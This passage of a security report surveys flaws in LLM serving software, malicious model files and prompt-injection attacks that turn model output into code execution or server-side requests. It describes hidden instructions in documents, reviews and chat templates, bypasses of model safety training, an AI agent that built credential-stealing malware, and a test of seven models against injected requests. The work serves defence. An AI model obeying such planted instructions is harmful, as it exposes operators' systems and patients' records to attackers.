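Memory errors also occur outside the RPC server. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes one in llama-server, the program that receives ordinary prompts. Once the model's context was full, a negative value for one setting could make the program write outside its allocated memory, which could crash it or possibly allow code execution. No fix was available when the flaw became public in January 2026. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including critical memory errors, at the DEF CON security conference in August.

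### Features that run code by design

Some programs run code from users by design, and they are vulnerable if the wrong people can use this feature or if the code can do too much. For example, the LiteLLM gateway lets administrators add guardrails, which check the prompts and answers that pass through it. Administrators can write custom guardrails in Python, and the gateway runs that code.

Shriki showed that this code could run as root on the server (CVE-2026-59821), so someone meant to manage only the gateway could take over the machine or container it runs on. The attacker needs administrator access, but anyone could get it on a gateway with no key or with the example key from the setup guide. LiteLLM has patched the flaw and changed the default that gave every visitor administrator rights when no key was set.

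CVE-2026-59822 is an authentication bypass in LiteLLM's endpoint for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The endpoint accepts LiteLLM's own keys as well as login tokens for other services, such as GitHub, which it passes on. LiteLLM could not recognise those tokens itself, so when a token failed its check, LiteLLM let the request through with an empty set of user details, even if the token was invalid.

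This bypass lets an attacker use any tool the operator has made available to all users. It does not itself run code on the gateway or give the attacker the administrator access needed to add a guardrail. If the hospital had made its database tool available in this way, a stranger who could reach the gateway could query patient records. A tool for running code, connected the same way, would let them run code wherever that tool runs. Patches are available for this flaw too, and CISA lists it as exploited.

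LiteLLM has also had a conventional command injection flaw, in which input could reach the operating system's shell (CVE-2026-136535). *LiteLLM LiteLLM* (Torres, 2026) lists 1.88.6, 1.89.7, 1.90.7 and 1.91.5 among the fixed versions.

Visual workflow builders have similar problems because their users often need to write small programs. In Langflow, users connect blocks on a screen and can write Python for a block. Versions before 1.3.0 had an endpoint that checked this Python for errors. The check executed parts of the code, and anyone could use the endpoint without logging in (CVE-2025-3248). The developers fixed this by requiring a login.

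A later Langflow flaw (CVE-2026-33017) needed a different fix. Langflow lets owners make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without an account. The endpoint for this also accepted a replacement workflow from the visitor and ran the Python code inside it. Requiring a login would have defeated the endpoint's purpose, so the safe approach is to run only the workflow that the owner saved. Version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw.

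Flowise, a similar tool, had a flaw in the form for connecting to an MCP server (CVE-2025-59528). The form asked for settings, but Flowise ran the text as JavaScript, much as the CWE-94 example program ran a list of numbers as Python. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw.

### Were the internal ports ever meant to face strangers?

Maintainers often reply that these ports are only for communication between trusted machines. vLLM's documentation tells operators to keep such traffic on a secured network. Faisal reports that llama.cpp's developers describe their RPC server as a proof of concept that is "fragile and insecure" and tell people never to run it on an open network.

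Most of these flaws affect optional features. For example, someone who runs llama.cpp on one machine without the RPC server is not exposed to CVE-2026-137567. Orca Security, whose researchers reported SGLang's March flaws, notes that the 9.8 out of 10 severity score for those flaws applies only when the affected feature is active.

But operators could not always tell which ports were open to other machines. One vLLM component unpickled data from clients, and operators could give it a private address. PyTorch, the machine learning library vLLM is built on, used that address only for outgoing connections and accepted incoming ones on every network interface, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. An operator could therefore follow vLLM's advice and still expose the port. PyTorch's developers said this behaviour was intentional, and vLLM has since worked around it.

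Some projects' own settings opened the ports to the network. When the affected SGLang modules were on, their message service accepted connections on all interfaces by default. KTransformers did the same in the mode with the pickle flaw. LMCache accepted connections only from its own machine by default, but its example configuration for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, opened the port on all interfaces.

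Oligo searched the public internet for the greeting that ZeroMQ sends when a program connects, and found thousands of ZeroMQ ports. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in real use, which shows that some operators had left internal ports open. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total doesn't show how many vulnerable engines were exposed.

The reply also depends on every machine on the internal network being trustworthy. JFrog warned LMCache's users that a firewall reduces the risk without removing it, because any machine that can still connect can run code. At the hospital, an attacker who had taken over a receptionist's computer could attack the inference engine if the network let that computer connect to it.

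The maintainers' reply does not apply to the flaws outside internal ports. SGLang's LoRA endpoint is part of its web interface, llama-server receives prompts, and Langflow's public workflows are meant for visitors.

### What fuzzing found in ordinary requests

Fuzzing means sending a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied fuzzing to vLLM and SGLang with a tool called GRIEF. They assumed an attacker who has ordinary access and sends only valid requests through documented endpoints. GRIEF varies the timing of these requests, how they overlap and when users cancel them, because some faults appear only when the engine handles several requests at once.

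The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each engine, using a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, though their breakdown by type adds up to 13. The engines' developers reproduced ten and accepted them as bugs, and two have CVE numbers. None of the three types that the researchers describe involves running an attacker's code. The engines could still have such flaws, because the tests left out malformed messages and internal ports.

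Seven of the findings, all confirmed, involved requests affecting each other's results. An engine saves time by storing its intermediate results for text it has processed and reusing them when a later request begins with the same text. In one bug, a request reused stale results from a different request, and its answer contained a wrong value copied from that request, with no error message. The tests used artificial prompts, but at the hospital a bug like this could put one patient's test result into an answer about another patient.

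A model's answers can vary for harmless reasons, so GRIEF repeated suspicious cases under controlled conditions. It found the first token (a word or part of a word) that differed between the original and repeated answers, then compared how likely the model was to produce each version. If the two were almost equally likely, GRIEF attributed the difference to rounding. If the original token was much less likely, it treated the difference as a probable fault in the engine.

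Four other findings were slowdowns. In the worst example, one user's requests to vLLM made other users wait 1,361 times as long for the first word of their answers, and then stopped those users' requests completely. The remaining two findings were crashes. In SGLang, individually valid requests could crash the server when it processed them together, because its record of which LoRA adapters were loaded became incorrect. The crash could come well after the requests that caused it, with other users' requests answered normally in between, which makes the cause hard to find in the logs.

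## How can a model file or software package bring hostile code in?

An attacker who cannot send requests to the hospital's system may still be able to run code on it, because the hospital downloads much of that system from other people. The model comes from a public repository, and the gateway, the inference engine and their supporting libraries come from public package indexes. Anyone who controls one of these files can try to make it run code when the hospital loads or installs it.

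### What a model download contains

Many open-weight models come from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public model repositories. Some repositories contain program code as well as the weights, settings and chat template. Each part can lead to code execution at a different moment:

| Part of the download | What it normally holds | When hostile code could run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers, which some formats store as Python objects | While a program loads the file |
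| Configuration | Settings, such as the number of layers | During loading, if a setting makes the library fetch more code |
| Custom Python code | Instructions for building an unusual kind of model | During loading, if the operator allows it |
| Chat template | Text with gaps for the system prompt and messages | When the engine arranges a conversation for the model |

The code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the model. If a researcher tries out a model on a laptop, that program usually runs under the researcher's own account, with its saved passwords and cloud keys. On the hospital's server, it runs under the inference engine's account, which is sometimes root.

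### Weights stored as pickles

PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, so loading a hostile model file can run code, just as loading a hostile message sent between an engine's processes can. The file can also contain real weights, so the model may work normally and give the operator no reason to suspect anything.

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes this route. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number format, dimensions and position in the file, and the rest of the file contains the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy those numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function for the loader to call. An attacker would instead need to find a bug in the loader, such as a memory error like those in llama.cpp.

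Many pickled files are still around. When loading one, PyTorch 2.6 and later versions rebuild only a limited set of object types by default. Version 2.6 also fixed a flaw that had let hostile files run code even in this restricted mode (CVE-2025-32434).

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. It cannot detect whether someone has altered them to make the model give false answers, and it does not secure the other files in the repository.

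### Code that comes with the model

Some models use designs that the usual software doesn't support, so their developers supply Python files that build the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, is supposed to execute these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, which is off by default. Turning it on lets the supplier's code do anything that a program installed by the user could do.

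Attackers do use this option. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of a small Llama model that appeared on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. Its configuration pointed to Python files that stole passwords and keys. If the option was on, these files ran before the library read any weights. According to the security company JFrog, an AI agent built the model and triggered the code on its own machine 14 seconds after uploading it, exposing its own access key and database password. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

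Several flaws have let model files run hostile code even when the option was off. The simplest was in the part of Transformers that loads LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), version 5.2.0 took the value of trust_remote_code from the downloaded configuration file even when the user had set it to false, so an attacker could turn the option on (CVE-2026-5241).

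Pluto Security's *unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* explains a flaw with a much wider reach (CVE-2026-4372), which the company's researchers found by tracing what Transformers does with a downloaded configuration file. It depended on three design choices:

- Transformers copied every field in the file into its own settings, including fields meant only for internal use.
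- One internal field chose the code for attention, the step in which a model relates the words in a text to each other. If its value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers treated it as a kernel, a package of faster code for graphics processors.
- Transformers downloaded the package and imported it, which ran the Python code inside without asking the user.

An attacker therefore needed two repositories, one with a plausible model and one with the hostile package, connected by a single line in the model's configuration. Hugging Face's developers had anticipated part of the danger. Transformers removed the internal field when saving a configuration and overrode a similar public field when loading one, but it did not check the internal field during loading.

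The code ran with all the permissions of whoever loaded the model. The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security notes that one common way of installing Transformers includes it, as do Hugging Face's reference container files, so machines with graphics processors were especially likely to have it.

Version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, fixed the flaw. Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, while GCVE lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate, because its researchers identified the release that introduced the vulnerable code.

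People and automated systems downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix. This greatly overstates how many machines were exposed, since one build system can download the same package many times a day. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that period. The download figures are more useful for showing how slowly people updated, because vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the fix.

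*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports three similar flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loads it. It is unclear which releases fix them or the LightGlue flaw, so operators should check the libraries' security advisories before loading unfamiliar models.

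A milder flaw affects Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 (CVE-2026-80047). When a model comes with its own code for generating text, Transformers saves that code to disk before asking the user for permission to run it. If the user refuses, the code doesn't run, but the file stays on disk. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) warns that a later, trusted load might execute the saved file. No patch was available on 1 September 2026, and CERT/CC advised users to inspect or clear the folder where Transformers keeps such files.

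### Chat templates

Developers usually write chat templates in Jinja, a template language. Unless the template engine restricts it, a Jinja template can access Python's own functions and, through them, the operating system.

A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, let a model file run hostile code (CVE-2024-34359). The package took the chat template from the model file and ran it in an unrestricted Jinja engine. An attacker could hide code in the template, and the code would run when the victim started a conversation with the model. Safetensors would not have prevented this, because the template is separate from the weights. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw in May 2024 by switching to Jinja's sandbox, a mode that blocks access to dangerous functions.

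A sandbox stops the template from running code on the server, but the template still controls the text that the model receives. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes two campaigns from November 2026 that exploited this. Both used GGUF, a format for llama.cpp and Ollama that packs weights, settings and the chat template into one file.

In one campaign, an account called Mir2k uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program would give an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Inference engines never read that part of the file, so the program could not start by itself. Mir2k then changed the chat templates so that the models began every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell. If someone ran the command, it unpacked and started the hidden program.

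The other campaign targeted AI agents that can run shell commands. Its templates added fake system instructions whenever a user's message contained a trigger phrase, such as "What is", which the hospital's doctors would type many times a day. The hospital's tools don't include a shell, but an agent with one might have fetched and run the attacker's script. This is a form of prompt injection in which the hostile text comes with the model, so checking users' messages and retrieved documents would not reveal it.

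Hugging Face disabled all five models from the two campaigns. A copy of one was still available in Ollama's public library on 28 November.

### How many public models are malicious, and what scanners miss

Malspark, a project run by a researcher who uses the name Root0ne, found the five models in a scan. Faisal reports that the scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The five malicious repositories would be about one in 650,000 of that total, and about one in 45,000 of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which included all five.

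These rates are probably too low, because a scan counts only malicious files that it recognises and that are online that day. Hugging Face had removed the 13 repositories that JFrog found two days earlier. Malspark's free scanner checks only chat templates and data hidden after the weights in GGUF files. If the full scan used similar checks, it would have missed most hostile pickles and Python files.

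The share of repositories that are malicious is also a poor measure of how many people download them. The five models had 2,428 downloads when Malspark published its findings. Pluto Security mentions a far more popular repository from 2026, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which the security company HiddenLayer exposed. It became the top trending repository on Hugging Face and had about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, although its victims had to start the malicious script themselves. Download counts can include automated requests, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

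Scanners missed some of these files. In Root0ne's tests, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live GGUF files. The pickle scanners' failure is unsurprising, since GGUF does not use pickle. One of the two copies of the hidden Windows program was also compressed so that it had no recognisable file signature. In the JFrog case, the attacker's second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A scanner that looked for code with trust_remote_code turned on would also have missed CVE-2026-4372, because the victims never turned that setting on.

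These cases show that scanners can miss malicious files, but not how often. Measuring the miss rate would require a large set of files already known to be malicious, including ones that no scanner had caught.

### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

Software packages are programs, so an attacker who controls one can run hostile code without exploiting a flaw in a loader. In October 2026, an attacker took over the release process of LiteLLM, the software the hospital uses as its gateway.

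*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, LiteLLM's developers put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. It contained the master key to their own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. They soon noticed, removed the file and identified the key as one to revoke, but never revoked it.

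On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub login token stored there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave control of every repository. It also bypassed the two-factor check that GitHub normally requires for sensitive changes. The attacker then ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

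A new release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. In the week of 21 October, the company relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository, then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs.

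The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages, at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. Container images followed at 11:46. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI blocked the release at 13:23, after nearly two hours. The last container images were gone by 14:20.

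*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two hostile components in the package. Both started whenever any Python program ran on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. One collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, server login keys and the model keys in LiteLLM's database, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The other was a backdoor that checked a file on GitHub every hour for a server address, then downloaded and ran code from that server.

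Neither component was in LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who reviewed the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. Checking the signature would not have helped either because, as the Korean report *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out, LiteLLM's official release system had signed the package. A signature can show which release system produced a file, but not whether an attacker controlled that system.

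The attack affected people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI during those two hours without specifying a version, and people who ran container images with general labels such as "latest". LiteLLM's private registry for enterprise customers was unaffected.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts at the victims' expense. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, report that somebody tested two keys from another breach that month even sooner, within 30 minutes of their theft.

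Build systems and mirrors often download a package repeatedly, so the 49,000 downloads do not measure the number of victims. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the release by 26 October, but victims may be unaware of the theft or prefer not to announce it.

Anyone who installed the release needs to delete the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version, such as 1.106.2, and then replace every password and key the machine could reach.

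This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, which no longer offers them. Initial evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the official release system, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process and moved releases into a separate repository, but in October the attacker went through the new process.

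### What limits an attack that arrives by download

None of these attacks needs an open port, because the hospital fetches the files itself. The hostile code in them then connects out to the attacker. Firewalls often allow outgoing connections by default, since staff and software need them for ordinary work.

Blocking outgoing connections from the servers that run the model would deny attackers much of the benefit. With those connections blocked, the malware in LiteLLM could not have sent out stolen keys or received new code. An attack using CVE-2026-4372 would have failed because Transformers could not have downloaded the hostile package.

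But the block has to be strict. The hospital might allow connections to Hugging Face to fetch models, but the malware JFrog found sent its stolen data there. LiteLLM's backdoor got its server address from GitHub, another site many firewalls allow. It is safer to download files on a separate machine, check them there and copy them to the server. That machine still needs protection, because a malicious package can run as soon as somebody installs or tests it, and a machine for building software often holds valuable keys.

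Hostile code can also do damage without contacting anyone. On the hospital's application server, it could use the assistant's database account to change or delete patient records. Giving each program only the permissions and keys it needs limits both this damage and data theft.

Another precaution is to wait before installing new releases. The malicious LiteLLM version and the container images were gone within three hours, so an organisation that installed only versions at least a few days old would have avoided them. Mir2k rewrote the two chat templates days after uploading the models, so an operator should also keep the exact copy of a model that somebody has checked instead of fetching the latest one each time. But waiting delays security fixes, and the slow move to Transformers 5.3.0 left many people with a known flaw for months. An organisation that delays routine releases therefore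 needs a faster way to approve urgent patches.

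## How can text given to the model end up running as code?

An attacker can also run code on the hospital's servers through the model, for example by hiding instructions in a referral letter. The attacker's text enters the prompt, the model follows the instructions in it, and the application passes part of the answer, such as an expression or a tool's inputs, to a sink. The attack fails if the model refuses, the application rejects the output, or the sink can't do anything harmful with it.

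Filtering prompts for malicious code is a weak defence, because the code often doesn't exist until the model writes it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that many different requests can lead a model to write the same code. The attacker may not need to know how to program, since a request in plain English can be enough.

### Code that the model writes

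Developers often have a model write a short program to do a calculation instead of working out the answer itself. *Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of a maths website where a user describes a problem, the model writes code to solve it, and the website runs the code. An attacker could instead ask for code that encrypts a connected database or returns its contents, which the website would then run.

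LangChain's LLMMathChain, a component for maths questions, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2023-29374). Ma and colleagues identified a version in which it is fixed. The hospital's calculation tool has the same basic design.

Asking the model for a short expression instead of a whole program is still dangerous. Langroid's query plans were vulnerable because Langroid evaluated such expressions with a function from pandas, a Python library for working with tables. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46725* (2025), version 0.53.15 cleans the input to stop "the most common attack vectors" and adds warnings to the documentation. The quoted wording suggests that less common attacks might still work. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46724* (2025) describes the same weakness and fix in a second Langroid component, which answers questions about tables.

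Some applications run database queries that the model writes, which allows a similar attack on the database.

### Tools that the model calls

To use a tool, the model names it and supplies its inputs, and an attacker may be able to influence both. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe a flaw in a popular agent, a program in which a model plans tasks and carries them out with tools. One of this agent's three tools searched documents after checking permissions, and it passed part of the search text to eval. An attacker only had to ask for that kind of search and include some Python in the text. The model would choose the vulnerable tool and copy the Python into its input. The developers have patched the flaw.

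A tool can also turn the model's text into a shell command. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) discuss a flaw (CVE-2025-5277) in aws-mcp-server, an MCP server that runs commands for managing Amazon cloud accounts. The server did not stop a second command from following the intended one. Outsiders often can't connect to such a server because it runs on a developer's own computer, but they could hide an instruction in a shared code file telling the model to add an extra command whenever it used the tool. If the developer opened that file in a coding assistant and later asked for a list of cloud storage folders, the attacker's command would run too. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian don't name a fixed version, so anyone using the server would need to ask the project whether the flaw has been fixed.

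Text sent to a model can run as code if the model turns it into a tool call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant (CVE-2026-22175). An attacker could send a message containing a shell command, and if the model turned the message into a call to the command tool, OpenClaw ran the command, which could reveal the server's password file. Nothing ran if the model only described the command in a sentence. OpenClaw has a patch for this flaw.

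Attacks on tools don't always run code. Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to a simple text format, has had two flaws of this kind. Ma and colleagues cite one (CVE-2025-5273) as an example of a tool flaw and identify a version that fixes it. The other (CVE-2025-5276) let an attacker use the model to fetch pages from the server's internal network, according to *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The developers added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could get around it.

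Shi and colleagues collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of them, outside input could reach a sensitive operation without adequate checks.

### Answers that a browser displays

A chat page is open to cross-site scripting if it inserts the model's answer into its HTML code without first converting special characters to harmless text. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on DeepSeek's chat website in 2024. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount that the prompt contained a script in Base64, which encodes data as ordinary letters and digits, and asked the model to decode it and output only the result. The page then ran the decoded script, which could read the user's login token. A filter that searched prompts for scripts would probably have missed it, because the script was readable only in the answer. DeepSeek has since fixed the flaw. To exploit the flaw against somebody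 else, an attacker would have had to get the text into that person's chat, perhaps through a document.

The danger lasts longer if the application saves the model's answer. The hospital's assistant files draft notes, so a malicious referral letter might make the model put a script in one. If the records page displayed notes without first converting them to plain text, the script would run in the browser of everyone who opened that patient's record.

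### Output that the server parses or treats as a template

The server may process a model's output before any tool or browser receives it. Some inference engines include a tool-call parser, which finds the tool's name and inputs in the model's text and converts them to structured data. If the parser evaluates an input as Python to work out whether it is a number or a list, it will run any code the input contains. vLLM's tool-call parser had a flaw (CVE-2025-9141), and Ma and colleagues identified a fixed version. An operator running a vulnerable parser could be at risk even if every tool were safe.

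Template engines create a similar problem. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an application, first documented by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, that passed the model's answer to Jinja as a template. An attacker could get the model to repeat Jinja code, which the engine then ran, giving the attacker access to the operating system. Checking the downloaded model files would not help, because the model writes the template during a conversation, whereas in the chat template attacks on model files the attacker writes it in advance. The safe approach is to keep the template fixed and insert the answer into it as plain text.

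### LLMSmith and the first systematic search

Liu, Deng and colleagues carried out the first systematic search for flaws of this kind and published the final version of their study in October 2024. They began by running a tool called LLMSmith on the source code of 11 frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex. LLMSmith searched for functions that execute code, such as eval, and traced which of each framework's public functions could end up calling them. It found 51 such chains of calls, 44 of which could run arbitrary code.

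The search found 20 vulnerabilities: 19 allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. Developers confirmed 17 of them, and the researchers obtained 13 CVE numbers. An attacker could trigger 17 of the 20 with a prompt. The other three required a malicious file or a direct network request, so under Ma and colleagues' definitions, they would probably belong to the ecosystem group. One of those three was in Langflow's endpoint for checking Python code, which Langflow later put behind a login in version 1.3.0.

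The researchers then looked for public web applications that might be vulnerable. They chose 24 whose published code used one of the dangerous functions and 27 whose descriptions suggested that they ran code. They first tested whether each application really ran code, because a model can make up a plausible result. In later prompts, they tried to run a system command, contact an outside server and finally install a program for remote control.

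The attacks worked on 17 of the 51 applications, with code execution on 16 and database injection on one. On 14, the researchers could open a command shell, and on four of those they could gain root access. These figures don't show how common the problem was among all applications, because the researchers picked ones that seemed likely to run code. The attacks' failure on the other 34 is weak evidence that those applications were secure, since about two-thirds of them were malfunctioning or could not run code.

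Seven of the 16 applications ran malicious code without any special effort by the attacker. Another seven required prompt injection or similar tricks to overcome the model's instructions or safety training. The remaining two restricted which Python code could run, but the researchers bypassed the restrictions.

PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, placed each question inside a long template and restricted the Python it would run. Short attack prompts often failed, apparently because the template had more influence on the model. The researchers got past both protections in versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1, from 2023. Liu, Zhang and colleagues later tested PandasAI and found no flaw of this kind.

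LlamaIndex's developers fixed a flaw in a component for querying tables (CVE-2023-39662), but Liu, Deng and colleagues got around the fix by using a third-party library. It is unclear whether a later release blocks this bypass, so operators should assume that the component can run arbitrary code.

### What later detectors add

LLMSmith traces function calls by reading code, which is difficult in Python because programs often choose which function to call while running. Liu, Zhang and colleagues addressed this with AgentFuzz, which tests a running agent with prompts. It first lists the agent's sinks. A language model then reads the names of the functions leading to each sink and writes a prompt that might make the agent use them. AgentFuzz tracks how far each prompt gets toward the sink, rewrites the most promising ones, then inserts harmless code to see whether it reaches the sink.

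AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 of the 20 popular open-source agents it was tested on. The researchers manually confirmed that an attacker could exploit all 34, though 14 of the flaws required tricks to get past the model's defences and five required a way around restrictions on code. They also found that developers often relied on the system prompt for protection. For example, the system prompt in TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, instructed the model to reject requests with potential security risks.

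The researchers also ran LLMSmith on the same agents. It found 10 of the flaws and raised 332 false alarms, while AgentFuzz raised none. When the researchers reviewed 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, they found one real flaw. Exploiting it required two messages in the same conversation, the first to store the malicious text and the second to make it run.

In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to reading code instead of running the application, which lets their tool cover far more software. But this time the search starts from the model's output, which the tool traces to 236 kinds of sink, meaning operations that are dangerous to perform on untrusted data. A language model then discards paths that an attacker could not influence or that the application already checks properly.

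TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and 7 for AgentFuzz. The comparison puts AgentFuzz at a disadvantage because it could not run many of the programs in the test. TaintP2X and AgentFuzz, the two newer tools, each did best in tests run by their own developers, so it isn't clear which is better overall.

He and colleagues also used TaintP2X to scan 4,772 open-source projects that used a language model and contained at least one sensitive function. It reported 101 paths from model output to a sink, in 75 projects. Many of these may not be real vulnerabilities. In a separate accuracy check, about a third of the tool's positive results were false alarms. The researchers reported 40 of the 101 to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five when the paper came out.

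One of their cases is AnyNode, an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI. AnyNode runs Python code written by a model. It blocked a list of dangerous functions, but the list left out a way of writing files, which the researchers used to create a file on the server. They don't report a fix.

These tools mostly look for one dangerous step at a time. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) extends fuzzing to flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence.

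### TicketOracle: one application with seven models

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested whether the model is at fault when the same attack works with one model and fails with another. They ran seven models in the same application, a concert website called TicketOracle. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it.

The attacks were server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker can't reach. The study did not cover code injection, so it does not show how often these models would write malicious code. But both kinds of attack begin with hostile text that leads the model to give a tool a harmful input.

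TicketOracle had an administrative interface that accepted requests only from its own machine. The assistant's tool ran on that machine, so it could reach the interface. In four scenarios, the attacker typed a request into the chat to test whether a network port was open, read user records, delete something, or trigger an action with no visible result. In the fifth, the attacker hid an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert.

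The researchers repeated the fifth scenario with a hardened system prompt, which listed the permitted addresses and instructed the model to refuse any others. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of ten:

| Model | Port test | User records | Deletion | No visible result | Hidden in review | Hidden in review, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
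| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hardened prompt stopped all the attacks typed into the chat, but it did not protect Llama from the hidden instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that hardening made Llama's result worse. Another explanation is that the attack changed, because the review in the hardened test included a fake notice that the target was now on the list of permitted addresses.

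The application was at fault in every successful attack, because its code never checked the address. The choice of model affected only how often the attacks worked. If the tool had accepted only a concert's identifier and built the address itself, no model could have used it to reach the administrative interface.

That still matters to organisations that host their own models. The first four models in the table have open weights, and each carried out at least one attack. Two of the three closed models refused every attack. The open models were also older, so the test can't separate the effect of openness from that of age.

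The zeros don't prove the models are safe either. Even if the ten attempts had been independent, a model that complies about a quarter of the time would have roughly a one in twenty chance of refusing all ten. The attempts were not independent, because each set of ten took place in a single conversation, and Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the request was repeated. The researchers also didn't try to improve their prompts against the models that refused.

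### Are these ordinary injection flaws or a new class?

Some researchers regard these as ordinary injection flaws with a model in between. *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023) lists remote code execution among the threats that are not inherent to AI. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts it too much, rather than creating the vulnerability itself. Passing unchecked text to eval or a web page was a mistake long before language models existed, and programmers already know how to avoid it.

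Others think the model makes these flaws a distinct class. Ma and colleagues write that they are "not merely conventional injection bugs", and He and colleagues call them a "novel vulnerability paradigm". One reason is that a model has no firm division between instructions and data, as David C argues in discussing prompt injection. Natural language therefore has no reliable escaping rule like the one that makes special characters harmless in HTML.

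Another reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that widely used scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep lose track of data when it passes through a model. A scanner can usually read a function's code to see how its output depends on its input, but it can't work this out from a model's weights. The model might copy an attacker's text, summarise it, reduce it to a yes or no, or ignore it. Treating all model output as dangerous produces too many false alarms.

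A tool called PRISM sorts each piece of text in a prompt by how much of it survives in the output and in what form, such as prose or code. Its F1 score for tracing dangerous data was 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best alternative and 47.5% for treating everything as dangerous. F1 combines the share of real cases a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The improvement suggests that scanners work better when they handle models differently from other functions.

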